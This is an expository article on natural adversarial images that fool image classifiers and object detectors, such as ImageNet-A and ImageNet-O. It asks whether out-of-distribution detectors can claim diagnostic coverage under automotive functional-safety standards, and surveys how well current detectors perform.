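# Natural adversarial examples and rare inputs encountered at fleet scale

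## Detectors as safety mechanisms and the meaning of diagnostic coverage

A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified input that people recognise easily and that a trained model gets wrong, often with high confidence. Most of the known cases are photographs, and the models that fail on them are image classifiers, which assign each image to a category such as "pedestrian" or "truck". Researchers have collected thousands of these photographs, most prominently in the test set ImageNet-A. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) defines an ordinary adversarial input, by contrast, as an intentional modification that makes a model fail with high confidence.

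Such images become a safety problem when a machine acts on the classifier's output. Engineers who build cars, drones or surgical robots expect the classifier to be wrong sometimes, so they run a detector alongside it that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar or an output looks unreliable. They would like to measure the detector's value with a single number. Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with malfunctioning electronics, already uses such a number, called diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that a safety mechanism detects or controls. Its meaning is precise for a memory chip but less obvious for a camera classifier.

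### From camera image to safe response

In a car that brakes automatically for people in the road, a classifier labels what is ahead from a camera image, and a planning program uses the label to decide whether to stop. Ferreira and colleagues use this example to show how much depends on the label. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle, but it cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow a little. A car that stopped for every obstacle would be nearly useless. Traditional safety monitors check rules about quantities such as braking distance, and their designs often assume that the perception is correct. If the classifier labels a pedestrian as a shadow, every rule such a monitor checks may still hold.

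A detector checks the car's perception using the image, the activations inside the neural network or the network's output, and typically reduces this to one score. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the car relies on another sensor, slows down or stops. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, already has a table of safe responses of this sort for conventional software, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces. Graceful degradation, in which the software prioritises functions to limit the harm from a failure, carries the strongest recommendation at the two strictest of the standard's four integrity levels. The strictest level adds independent parallel redundancy, a separate channel for the same job.

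That last item is hard to supply for a camera. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks, so the independent channel would often be another network. For some errors, recovery also cannot depend on finding a better label. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model has no category for dogs. The model cannot classify the dog correctly, so the car has to respond without a correct label.

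The event to fear in this chain is a miss: the classifier makes a dangerous error and the detector raises no alarm.

### What the alarm threshold trades

One of the simplest detectors uses the classifier's own confidence. The classifier spreads a total probability of 1 over its categories, and the detector computes

anomaly score = 1 − probability of the top category

and raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Set the threshold at 0.10. An image that the classifier calls a truck with probability 0.97 scores 0.03 and passes. An image split 0.55 to 0.40 between truck and bus scores 0.45 and sets off the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs and interrupts more good ones. At any usable setting, an image that the classifier gets wrong with probability 0.97 passes exactly as a correct one would.

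Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed outliers. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and then added outliers from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. The best result came from the confidence detector on a network that was 94.6 percent accurate on familiar images. A threshold that gave false alarms on 5 percent of familiar images caught 42 percent of the outliers. Out of 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 outliers, that means 50 false alarms and 580 missed outliers. The two collections overlap somewhat, so no detector could have separated them completely, and the networks are small by current standards. Even without these limitations, changing the threshold to catch more outliers would tend to cause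 more false alarms.

In the same experiments, Henriksson and colleagues tried twelve combinations of network, training recipe and detector. In three of them, the detector caught no outliers at the 5 percent setting. Detection generally improved with training quality, but two of those three combinations used a network trained with the recipe that gave it its highest accuracy.

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is also far too high for a car. At ten images a second, each treated as a separate decision, it would mean an alarm every two seconds on average. The safe response to an alarm can itself be dangerous. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe robotaxis that immobilised themselves to avoid a crash and obstructed emergency crews. Designers therefore have good reasons to set the threshold so that alarms are rare, although the detector then misses more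 of the inputs it should flag.

### The ratio and its bands

Diagnostic coverage comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, of which ISO 26262 is the adaptation for road vehicles. The sensor maker SICK defines it in SICK's *Diagnostic coverage* as a ratio of two failure rates:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

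The undetected remainder follows directly, and Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* gives it as

undetected rate = dangerous failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

The first edition of ISO 26262, as quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of the "hardware element" failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. An annex to the standard's hardware part grades the coverage of typical mechanisms against typical failure modes as low (60 percent), medium (90 percent) or high (99 percent), according to a Chinese engineering guide, *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)*. The contents list for that part (ISO, 2011) marks the annex as informative, so the grades are guidance and not a requirement.

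Suppose a component makes one dangerous error per 100,000 hours. With 99 percent coverage, one error in a hundred escapes detection, which leaves one undetected error per 10 million hours.

| Band | Coverage | Undetected errors, starting from 1 dangerous error per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 1 per 250,000 hours |
| Medium | 90% | 1 per 1 million hours |
| High | 99% | 1 per 10 million hours |

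Near the top of the scale, the undetected rate is very sensitive to the coverage figure. If the true coverage is 98 percent instead of 99, the undetected rate doubles to one per 5 million hours. An engineer who claims the high band therefore needs evidence good enough to distinguish 99 percent coverage from 98.

### Why the measure suits hardware

For hardware, the evidence can be good. ISO 26262, as quoted in *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014), defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs unpredictably during an element's lifetime and "follows a probability distribution". Engineers state the rates in fits, where one fit is one failure in a billion hours (*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, 2018). The component in the worked case starts at 10,000 fits and falls to 100 after 99 percent coverage.

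An engineer can list the ways a memory cell or processor core fails, assign a rate to each, and work out which failures a given safety mechanism would catch. If the answer is unclear, the engineer can inject the fault and see whether the mechanism detects it. The rates are fairly stable because they come from the physics and ageing of mass-produced parts. Faults in different cars' chips are ordinarily independent of each other.

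Independence also matters inside the car. A common design runs two processors in lockstep and compares their outputs cycle by cycle. The comparison catches nearly every random fault, since two separate faults will hardly ever corrupt both outputs identically, but it fails when both outputs contain the same error. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2018) uses this case to illustrate a common mode failure, in which several elements fail in the same manner. According to the standard, one shared cause, such as an over-voltage that many parts cannot withstand, is enough to produce such a failure.

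Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that manufacturers manage systematic failures through rigorous development and exclude them from the random-failure metrics. These failures come from flaws in design or process that are present in every copy of a product. A software bug, for example, is in every copy of the program and causes a failure whenever the conditions for it occur, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a transistor does.

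### What changes when the failing part is a trained model

A classifier's error is more like a software bug than a transistor failure, because a trained network in normal operation is a fixed function. If it misclassifies an image, it will misclassify that image every time, as will every other vehicle running the same version. Real cameras never produce exactly the same image twice, so in practice the error recurs across a set of similar images. Chance affects which scenes the camera encounters, but the error doesn't require a random event inside the machine.

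This gives the "failure rate" of a classifier a different content. Call E the set of inputs on which the classifier makes a dangerous error. Then

dangerous error rate = inputs per hour × share of those inputs that fall in E

and the detector's coverage is the share of arrivals in E on which it raises an alarm. Both quantities depend on the operating distribution, the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, that a deployed system really meets. A car that moves from a dry city to a snowy one keeps its classifier and its detector, yet its error rate and its coverage can both change, because different members of E now arrive. One coverage figure is thus an average over conditions in which the detector may do very differently.

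At ten images a second, a classifier processes 36,000 an hour, so one dangerous error per 100,000 hours is one error in 3.6 billion images. The effective count is smaller, because successive frames are nearly alike and a mistake usually has to persist over several of them to be dangerous, but it is still far larger than ordinary test sets. Nobody can list the members of E in advance the way an engineer lists the failure modes of a chip, and testers can inject only those that somebody has already found.

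### Which standard covers what

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour caused by random hardware failures or systematic failures. Koopman and Widen interpret it as implicitly assuming that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. A camera classifier can violate that assumption by failing to recognise a cyclist in low sun even though the lens is clean, the chip has no fault, and the software runs as its developers wrote it.

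ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this second situation. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which can be a gap in the specification or a technical limit of the system. A circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, such as the low sun, is a triggering condition. Henriksson and colleagues give misclassification by an automotive perception system as an example of a problem within the standard's scope. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) likewise places perception failures outside the random hardware fault model of ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, developers search for unknown unsafe situations, reduce the risk from those they find, and repeat the cycle until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Henriksson and colleagues argue that this process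 should lead to a safety requirement for a detector.

The newest of the three documents is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It tailors or extends both earlier standards for AI elements in vehicles. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", the category that best fits a wrong label from an intact network. The introduction also includes the use of AI "as a safety mechanism", which describes a learned detector.

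ISO's public pages do not settle whether such a detector may claim diagnostic coverage. ISO 26262 defines the term by reference to the failure rate of a hardware element, so the definition, read literally, excludes detecting misclassifications when the hardware is working correctly. The scope, introduction and clause titles of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention diagnostic coverage. The introduction states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, given the variety of applications and the speed of change, and it directs developers to build an assurance argument for each project. One clause covers the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments, but no public page assigns a detector of unfamiliar inputs to the 60, 90 or 99 percent band. This may change, because ISO lists the ISO 26262 vocabulary as a standard to be revised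 and gave ISO/PAS 8800 the same status in February 2026.

### How safety researchers treat detectors

Recent work on safety assurance gives detectors a conditional role. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews them as support for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not represent. An alarm on such an input warns that the assumptions behind the safety case may no longer hold.

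Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate the possible gaps. A Chinese sign lies outside the intended domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set may contain so few pictures of it that the model never learns it. The model may fail to recognise a third sign because the developers chose training settings that maximised the overall score. The car's builders made no promise about the Chinese sign, but the other two can cause errors on roads where the car is meant to drive.

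Dario and colleagues sort detectors by what they look for. Some check that the vehicle is within its specified operating conditions, some flag inputs that deviate from the training data, and some try to predict directly when the model is about to fail. They class all of them as fault-tolerance mechanisms, like the lockstep comparison. Citing earlier work by Guérin and others, they also argue that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, because a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar-looking one. Ferreira and colleagues reach the same view and recommend judging detectors by the wrong predictions they catch.

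Diagnostic coverage is a share of dangerous errors, whereas the 42 percent in the experiment by Henriksson and colleagues is a share of outliers. Suppose that 40 of every 100 dangerous errors come from unfamiliar inputs and 60 from inputs that look familiar. A detector that catches 90 percent of the errors in the first group and none in the second has a coverage of 36 percent, which is below the low band, but it would score 90 percent on a benchmark of unfamiliar images.

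An engineer can still compute a detector's diagnostic coverage by counting the dangerous errors in a test and how many of them came with an alarm, and can then use the result in the arithmetic of the worked case. This applies a hardware measure to a failure that depends on the world outside the machine. Natural adversarial examples make that harder to justify, because a classifier can be both wrong and confident on them. The question is whether a large fleet will meet such inputs in ordinary operation, without an attacker, and whether the detector's average coverage then overstates the protection it gives.

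## How natural images that fool classifiers are collected and why they work

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its 1,000-category version was for years the standard test of image classifiers. Its test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, so a high score gives little idea of which photographs a classifier would get wrong. To find such photographs, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered a very large number of images from the web and kept only those that a chosen model misclassified, a method called adversarial filtration. The remaining images became ImageNet-A.

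### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network in very wide use at the time. Before downloading any images, they picked 200 of the 1,000 categories so that any confusion between them would be a glaring error, like calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. They left out categories that overlap (honeycomb and bee), that often serve as a backdrop (valley), or that have changed in appearance since 2012 (iPod). Most of the 200 are animals and everyday objects, but they also include the ambulance and the school bus.

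They then downloaded photographs whose user-supplied labels matched a category, from sources including the wildlife site iNaturalist and the photo site Flickr. The filtering had four steps:

1. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. If either model got any crop right, the photograph was out.
2. A photograph was also out if either model gave the correct category more than 15 percent confidence.
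3. No single confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear more than 15 times on the shortlist.
4. Graduate students, who had memorised the categories, spent several months picking clear photographs that showed only one of them.

This left 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students classify about 90 percent of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually do at least that well on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. DenseNet-121, a network that wasn't used in the filtering, classified about 2 percent of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly.

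The rules put a ceiling on confidence in the correct category but no floor under confidence in the wrong one, so ImageNet-A mixes confident errors with hesitant ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, print examples of both. A relative of ResNet-50 calls a stingray a volcano with 88 percent confidence, and calls a garter snake a stone wall with 32 percent. (A companion set, ImageNet-O, does select for high confidence, using objects from outside the 1,000 categories.)

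The photographs are also far from typical. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two image collections by the features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either set. The 2 percent score therefore does not estimate how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs.

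### Failures that transfer between models

The two filter models score zero on ImageNet-A by construction, but other models fail too. If models made their errors independently, a second model with 90 percent accuracy would get roughly 90 percent of these photographs right, perhaps somewhat less because web photographs are harder than ImageNet's. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of ImageNet-A's creators, uses a strict definition of "transfer", under which a model that had no part in the filtering does not score significantly better, on average, than the filter model.

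| Model | Difference from the filter models | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | Training run only | 2.17% |
| AlexNet | Older, simpler network | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | Different wiring between layers | 2.16% |
| ResNet-152 | Three times as many layers | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | About ten times the training data | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152 | More layers, redesigned building blocks | 22.4% |
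| DeiT-base | Vision transformer, no convolutions | 28.2% |

Random guessing among 200 categories would give 0.5 percent accuracy. The top three rows of the table, all from Hendrycks and colleagues, easily meet Basart's definition. DeiT-base does not, because its 28 percent accuracy is well above zero. It still misclassifies most of the photographs, even though nobody selected them to fool a transformer.

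Simple changes to training did very little to improve accuracy. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to pixels, lowered accuracy from 2.17 to 1.68 percent. Retraining on pictures repainted with the textures of artworks, so that the network would rely less on texture, added 0.13 points. The best data-augmentation method, which pastes pieces of training images into one another, reached 7.3 percent.

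Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, and its accuracy stayed below 2 percent. This result is discouraging for anyone who plans to collect the images a model gets wrong and retrain on them, although 80 percent of the set is only 30 photographs per category.

Transfer also weakens the case for using a second neural network as a camera's independent parallel channel. Two networks with similar designs, trained on the same data, would both misclassify most of ImageNet-A. The lower rows of the table suggest that a very different second network would help, but much less than it would if the two networks' errors were independent.

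### Natural Adversarial Objects

A car must locate objects as well as identify them, so it typically uses an object-detection model, which draws a box around each object and labels it. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied adversarial filtration to such models. They used EfficientDet-D7, then among the most accurate, which was trained on the MSCOCO dataset to detect 80 everyday categories. They ran it on the training images of OpenImages, about 1.9 million photographs that people had already annotated with 600 categories.

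They looked for two kinds of error made with more than 80 percent confidence. In one, the model puts a box where the annotations show no object. In the other, the box matches a real object but the label is wrong. Unlike the ImageNet-A rules, this rule requires the model to be confident in its wrong answer. Five people then checked each candidate and voted. They discarded cases where the original annotation was wrong, and objects that were blurred, partly hidden or only depicted, for instance on a billboard. The final dataset has 7,934 images.

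Object-detection models are usually scored by mean average precision. For each category, the evaluator sorts the model's predictions from most to least confident and, moving down the list, tracks the share of predictions that are correct so far (precision) against the share of real objects found so far (recall). Average precision is the area under that curve, and the final score is the mean over all categories, here out of 100. Suppose the test images contain two dogs. A model that finds both before making any false prediction scores 100 for dogs. If its most confident "dog" prediction is false and the next two are correct, the score drops to about 67. Confident false predictions can therefore lower the score a lot, and Lau and colleagues had filled their set with images that produce them.

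EfficientDet-D7 fell from 53.4 on MSCOCO to 13.6 on the new set. The drop is partly due to selection, because this model was used to filter the images, but six other models also did badly, scoring between 10.0 and 15.2. Faster R-CNN, an older model that scored only 21.2 on MSCOCO, scored 13.5 on the new set, nearly matching EfficientDet-D7. Lau and colleagues conclude that several years of progress on MSCOCO brought no improvement on these images.

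The study's second measure complicates the conclusion by excluding errors on objects outside the 80 categories, such as a shark that the model labels an airplane. Many of the errors are of this kind. Without them, EfficientDet-D7's score rises to 26.6, which is still half its normal score, while Faster R-CNN's rises to 22.8, slightly above its MSCOCO result. Faster R-CNN's drop therefore seems to come entirely from objects it had no label for, although the comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixtures of objects.

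### Background, texture and gaps in the training data

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several patterns in classifiers' errors. Classifiers overgeneralise visual concepts, for example by labelling a digital clock a keyboard. They also rely too much on colour. One image that a model confidently labels a banana gets the right label once its colours change. Classifiers also mistake an object's frequent surroundings for the object itself, predicting a shovel from snow or a hummingbird from a hummingbird feeder. Errors can persist across many video frames even when the wrong label changes, as when frames of a swimming alligator were variously labelled cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

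Li and colleagues tested one of these observations. They suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds explain much of ImageNet-A's difficulty, and had volunteers draw a box around the object in each photograph. Cropping to the box raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0 to 25.17 percent. Cropping also enlarges the object, so they repeated the test with the objects kept close to their original size, and the model still reached 16.94 percent. They attribute those 16.94 points to removing the background and the remaining gain of about 8 points to enlarging the object.

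ResNet-50's score starts at zero only because the photographs were filtered to remove those it classified correctly, so almost any change to the rest would lead it to classify some correctly. Larger input images alone, with a little retraining, raised its score to 3.91 percent. But cropping also raised the score of ResNeXt-101, which was not used in the filtering, from 5.85 to 34.80 percent, so the gain from cropping is not just an artefact of the selection. Li and colleagues controlled for image size only with ResNet-50, so it is unknown how much of ResNeXt-101's gain came from enlargement.

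*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports a much smaller effect in tests on a version of ImageNet-A that shows only the foreground object. A ResNet-50 gained just 2.8 points, and models trained without labels did worse than on the full photographs. A cut-out object looks unlike anything in ordinary training data, which may hold the scores down, whereas a rectangular crop still looks like a photograph.

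Lau and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about object-detection models. They cut out the object that a model was most confident about and placed it in front of six new backgrounds, including a beach, a forest and a road. The model's confidence in its label barely changed. They also scrambled the object by swapping patches within its box three times, until its shape was hardly recognisable. Confidence fell only modestly, and the model still labelled a scrambled shark an airplane, even though the surrounding water was a reason to doubt that label. They infer that the model relies on local texture and small parts, and makes too little use of the surroundings.

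The two results are compatible because the models learn from different information. A classifier receives a whole photograph and one label, and nothing in its training distinguishes the fox from the snow behind it. An object-detection model also receives a box around the object, so it learns to focus on what is inside. When Li and colleagues built object-detection models around existing classifiers, every one beat the plain classifier on ImageNet-A, which fits this explanation. Both kinds of model are misled by texture. Since vehicles mostly use object detection, the findings of Lau and colleagues are probably the better guide to their errors, and removing the background would do little to reduce those errors.

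The behavior found in the patch and background tests cannot by itself explain why the models misclassify these particular images. The models behaved in much the same way on ordinary MSCOCO images, where relying on texture usually gives the right answer.

A third explanation, gaps in the training data, does separate the two groups. MSCOCO's makers found their photographs by searching Flickr for the 80 categories, and "fish" is not among them, so the collection has few underwater scenes. Lau and colleagues plotted the images of MSCOCO, OpenImages and their own set on a map that places similar images close together. Their fooling images cluster where MSCOCO has few images, and each of three regions they examined had its own typical mistake: fish labelled as birds, insects as umbrellas and vans as trucks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on comparing regions of a flattened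 map by eye. The explanation would account for transfer, however, since models trained on the same collection share its gaps.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

These scores are all out of date. The strongest recent results come from vision encoders trained on billions of captioned web images. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that a larger system, such as a chatbot or a robot, can use. It can also classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing each image with a short text description of each category. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scores 92.6 percent zero-shot on ImageNet-A, about the same as the human estimate.

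Size still matters a great deal, but encoders of similar size can also differ widely on ImageNet-A. The same source lists three small encoders of about 100 million parameters that score 76.2, 78.2 and 78.4 percent on standard ImageNet, and 45.1, 55.0 and 62.4 percent on ImageNet-A. An engineer who compared only their standard scores, which differ by about two points, would miss a gap of about seventeen points on ImageNet-A.

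Mid-size encoders fall in between. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who work on robotics at the car maker Xpeng, tested five of them in September 2026 and found scores from 79.9 to 90.2 percent. They also built two versions of their own encoder, one with a form of attention that needs less computation, to process high-resolution images faster. That version lost 0.4 points on standard ImageNet and 2.1 points on ImageNet-A, the largest loss among the five ImageNet test sets they used. This is only one comparison, but vehicle makers that reduce computation may lose the most accuracy on hard images.

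*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models, which link images with text. CLIP encoders hardened against attacks by adversarial fine-tuning averaged 34.17 percent on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP. Natural failures and malicious pixel changes seem to be separate problems, and defending against malicious changes can make natural failures worse. Jia and colleagues again find that CLIP relies heavily on local texture. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders, did best overall.

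Models may also score well on ImageNet-A partly because they saw its photographs, or similar ones, during training. The photographs come from public websites, and Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that models trained on web images might have learned from photographs with a similar origin. The Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion public image-text pairs. These studies don't report how many of the 7,500 ImageNet-A photographs, or closely similar ones, were in the training data.

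Even at face value, 92.6 percent accuracy means the best encoder gets about 555 photographs wrong. Faulty labels explain some of these errors. When Li and colleagues cropped the set, they removed 127 images, including an "ambulance" photograph with no ambulance in it. If the encoder failed on all 127, more than 400 errors would remain.

### Newer sets and repeated filtering

Newer test sets require more than a single label from a model. *NaturalBench* (2024) describes 10,000 test questions about unmodified photographs. To create them, researchers searched captioned photographs for pairs where two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched an image with the other image's caption. ChatGPT then wrote questions with a different answer for each image, such as whether two people are looking in the same direction, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. Each test item pairs two images with two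 questions, and the strictest score gives a point only if a model answers all four combinations correctly. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing does this one time in sixteen.

People scored above 90 percent. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when the test appeared, scored more than 50 points lower, and several popular open models barely beat chance. Many models tended to give the same answer regardless of the image. Filtering with two older models had again produced images that were hard for dozens of others, including large multimodal models. These scores are for 2024 models, and today's are far more capable, so the gap can't be assumed to be as large for them.

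NaturalBench argues that test sets now go out of date within months or a few years and that researchers should keep collecting new ones. Repeating its procedure on a second collection of captioned photographs produced 4,000 more questions. Anyone could update ImageNet-A in the same way by running the best current encoder on a fresh pool of web photographs and keeping the ones it gets wrong.

A search for natural images that fool a particular classifier would almost certainly succeed, so success alone would prove little. A model that errs on 10 percent of photographs yields 7,500 failures from a pool of 75,000, and a model that errs on one in 10,000 yields the same number from 75 million, which is fewer than the web holds. (Human checking would discard many, so the real pools would have to be larger.) Both models would score zero on the sets built from their own failures, although one is a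 thousand times more reliable than the other. The score shows only that failures exist. Estimating how often they would occur in deployment requires knowing the size of the pool and how closely it resembles the images the deployed model receives.

The new encoder's score of 92.6 percent on ImageNet-A means that it correctly classifies most of the photographs selected because ResNet-50 got them wrong. The score doesn't measure the encoder's own weaknesses, because nobody selected the photographs for its errors. Each trained model has its own set E of dangerously misclassified inputs. The encoder's better accuracy on standard photographs suggests that its E is smaller than ResNet-50's, as well as different, but a test set filtered against ResNet-50 can't measure how much smaller.

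Repeated filtering is more informative when researchers also test people and other models on the result. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale. They removed photographs with very small objects, cropped the rest, and filtered again to keep only those that ResNet-50 misclassified, which left 3,286 images. ResNet-50 therefore scored zero again. ResNeXt-101 reached 13.39 percent and the best classifier they tried reached 49.57 percent, so the models still shared many failures after most of the background was removed.

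Two trained volunteers scored 79.5 and 76.7 percent on a sample of 600 images, and both misclassified 47 of them. Images that were hard for the volunteers also tended to be hard for the models. Selecting images that a model got wrong had therefore also selected some photographs that are hard for anyone, which are not natural adversarial examples. As models improve, such photographs could make up a growing share of the images a filter selects, so each new set needs to be tested on people.

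## How detectors perform on such images and why they fail together with the classifier

A classifier's error on a natural image becomes a miss only if the detector also fails to flag the image. Researchers have tested detectors mostly on images of things the classifier never learned, and less often on the classifier's own errors, which are what a detector in a car has to catch. Results on the two tasks differ considerably. Software engineers in the 1980s also worked out a general reason to expect a detector to be weakest on the same images as the classifier.

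### What detectors measure

Researchers still use the classifier's confidence in its top category as the baseline for newer detection methods, most of which belong to a few families:

- Logit scores, such as Max-Logit and Energy, use the raw category scores before the network turns them into probabilities.
- Feature distances, such as Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest neighbours (KNN), measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's last internal layer. ViM combines such features with the logits.
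- Activation-shaping methods, such as ReAct and ASH, clip or remove some of the network's internal activations before computing a logit score.
- Box monitors record the range of each internal feature on the training images and raise an alarm when a new image falls outside it.
- Uncertainty methods compare the predictions of several networks, or of one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off.
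- Consistency checks flag predictions that make no sense over time, such as an object that vanishes for one frame.
- Input monitors ignore the classifier and check the image's own statistics, such as brightness, or data from other sensors.

All but the last detector depend on what a neural network has computed from the image, usually the same network that produced the label. They therefore take little computation to run, but if the network has represented the image incorrectly, the detector has to work from that incorrect representation.

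### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, to test detectors on objects the classifier has no category for. They took ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, and removed the 1,000 categories that ordinary ImageNet classifiers are trained on. From the rest they kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which looks a lot like a triceratops, a category the classifier was trained on.

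The researchers mixed these images with ordinary validation photographs from 200 known categories and ranked them all by anomaly score. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, treating unfamiliar images as the positives. A random ranking would score 16.67 percent, because one image in six was unfamiliar. Ranking by ResNet-50's confidence scored 16.2 percent.

Three other methods did no better. A network with an extra branch trained to estimate its own confidence scored 14.3 percent. Training a network to predict how far an image had been rotated had helped with similar problems, but here it left the score at 16.2 percent. Max-Logit was slightly worse than plain confidence across more than ten models.

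Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images for high confidence and then tested a detector that relies on low confidence, so ResNet-50 was bound to score poorly. They point out that networks that had no part in the selection also did poorly. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1 percent, VGG-19 16.8 and ResNet-152 18.0. The vision transformer DeiT-base did best at 24.8, still much closer to chance than to 100. The evidence that other detection methods fail is weaker. Max-Logit uses nearly the same information as confidence, so its failure adds little, and that leaves only two methods that differ much from the one used for selection.

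Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's *In or Out?* (2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found that 20.2 percent of the ImageNet-O sample contained an object from the 1,000 known categories. One of the supposedly unknown categories is "pickle", although "cucumber" is a known one. A classifier that confidently labels a pickle a cucumber is nearly right, but the benchmark counts the label as an error the detector should have caught.

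Current detectors do far better on ImageNet-O. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that a refined version of Mahalanobis distance misses 18.0 percent of the images when the threshold allows false alarms on 5 percent of familiar ones, and 12.3 percent on a cleaned sample without known objects. Part of this progress may come from prior exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the test becomes trivial for a network trained on ImageNet-22K, and the best detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested used networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a version of the same collection. Either way, the near-chance scores come from networks of around 2020 and do not show that detectors in general fail on natural images.

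### Cleaner tests and current results

Most recent studies report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses at a fixed rate of false alarms, nearly always 5 percent. This share is usually called FPR95. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5 percent of images would miss 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

The standard benchmark is OpenOOD. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes its ImageNet version as having two "near" sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, and three "far" sets, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The near sets are harder because their categories resemble the known ones.

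Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO after finding that older sets were badly contaminated with known objects. In Places and Species, two popular sets, more than half of the sampled images contained one. Such contamination can penalise the better model. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which was counted as a missed outlier. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which was counted as a successful detection. For NINCO, the team examined every image themselves and kept 5,879 in 64 categories.

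On NINCO, a ResNet-50's confidence missed 72.4 percent of the images, averaged over categories. The best pairing they tried, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, missed 27.5 percent. By September 2026 the lowest figure in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* was 16.9 percent. Its best results on other sets vary widely:

| Test set | Contents | Lowest share missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 individually checked images | 16.9% |
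| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images selected to fool a ResNet-50 | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 images, visually similar to ImageNet's | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images from categories close to known ones | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 images from inside ImageNet's own validation set | 65.0% |

No single detector achieves all of these figures, since the best method differs from set to set. The SSB-hard figure also makes detectors look worse than they are, because many SSB-hard images contain known objects. On a cleaned sample of 208 images, the best detector missed 24.0 percent.

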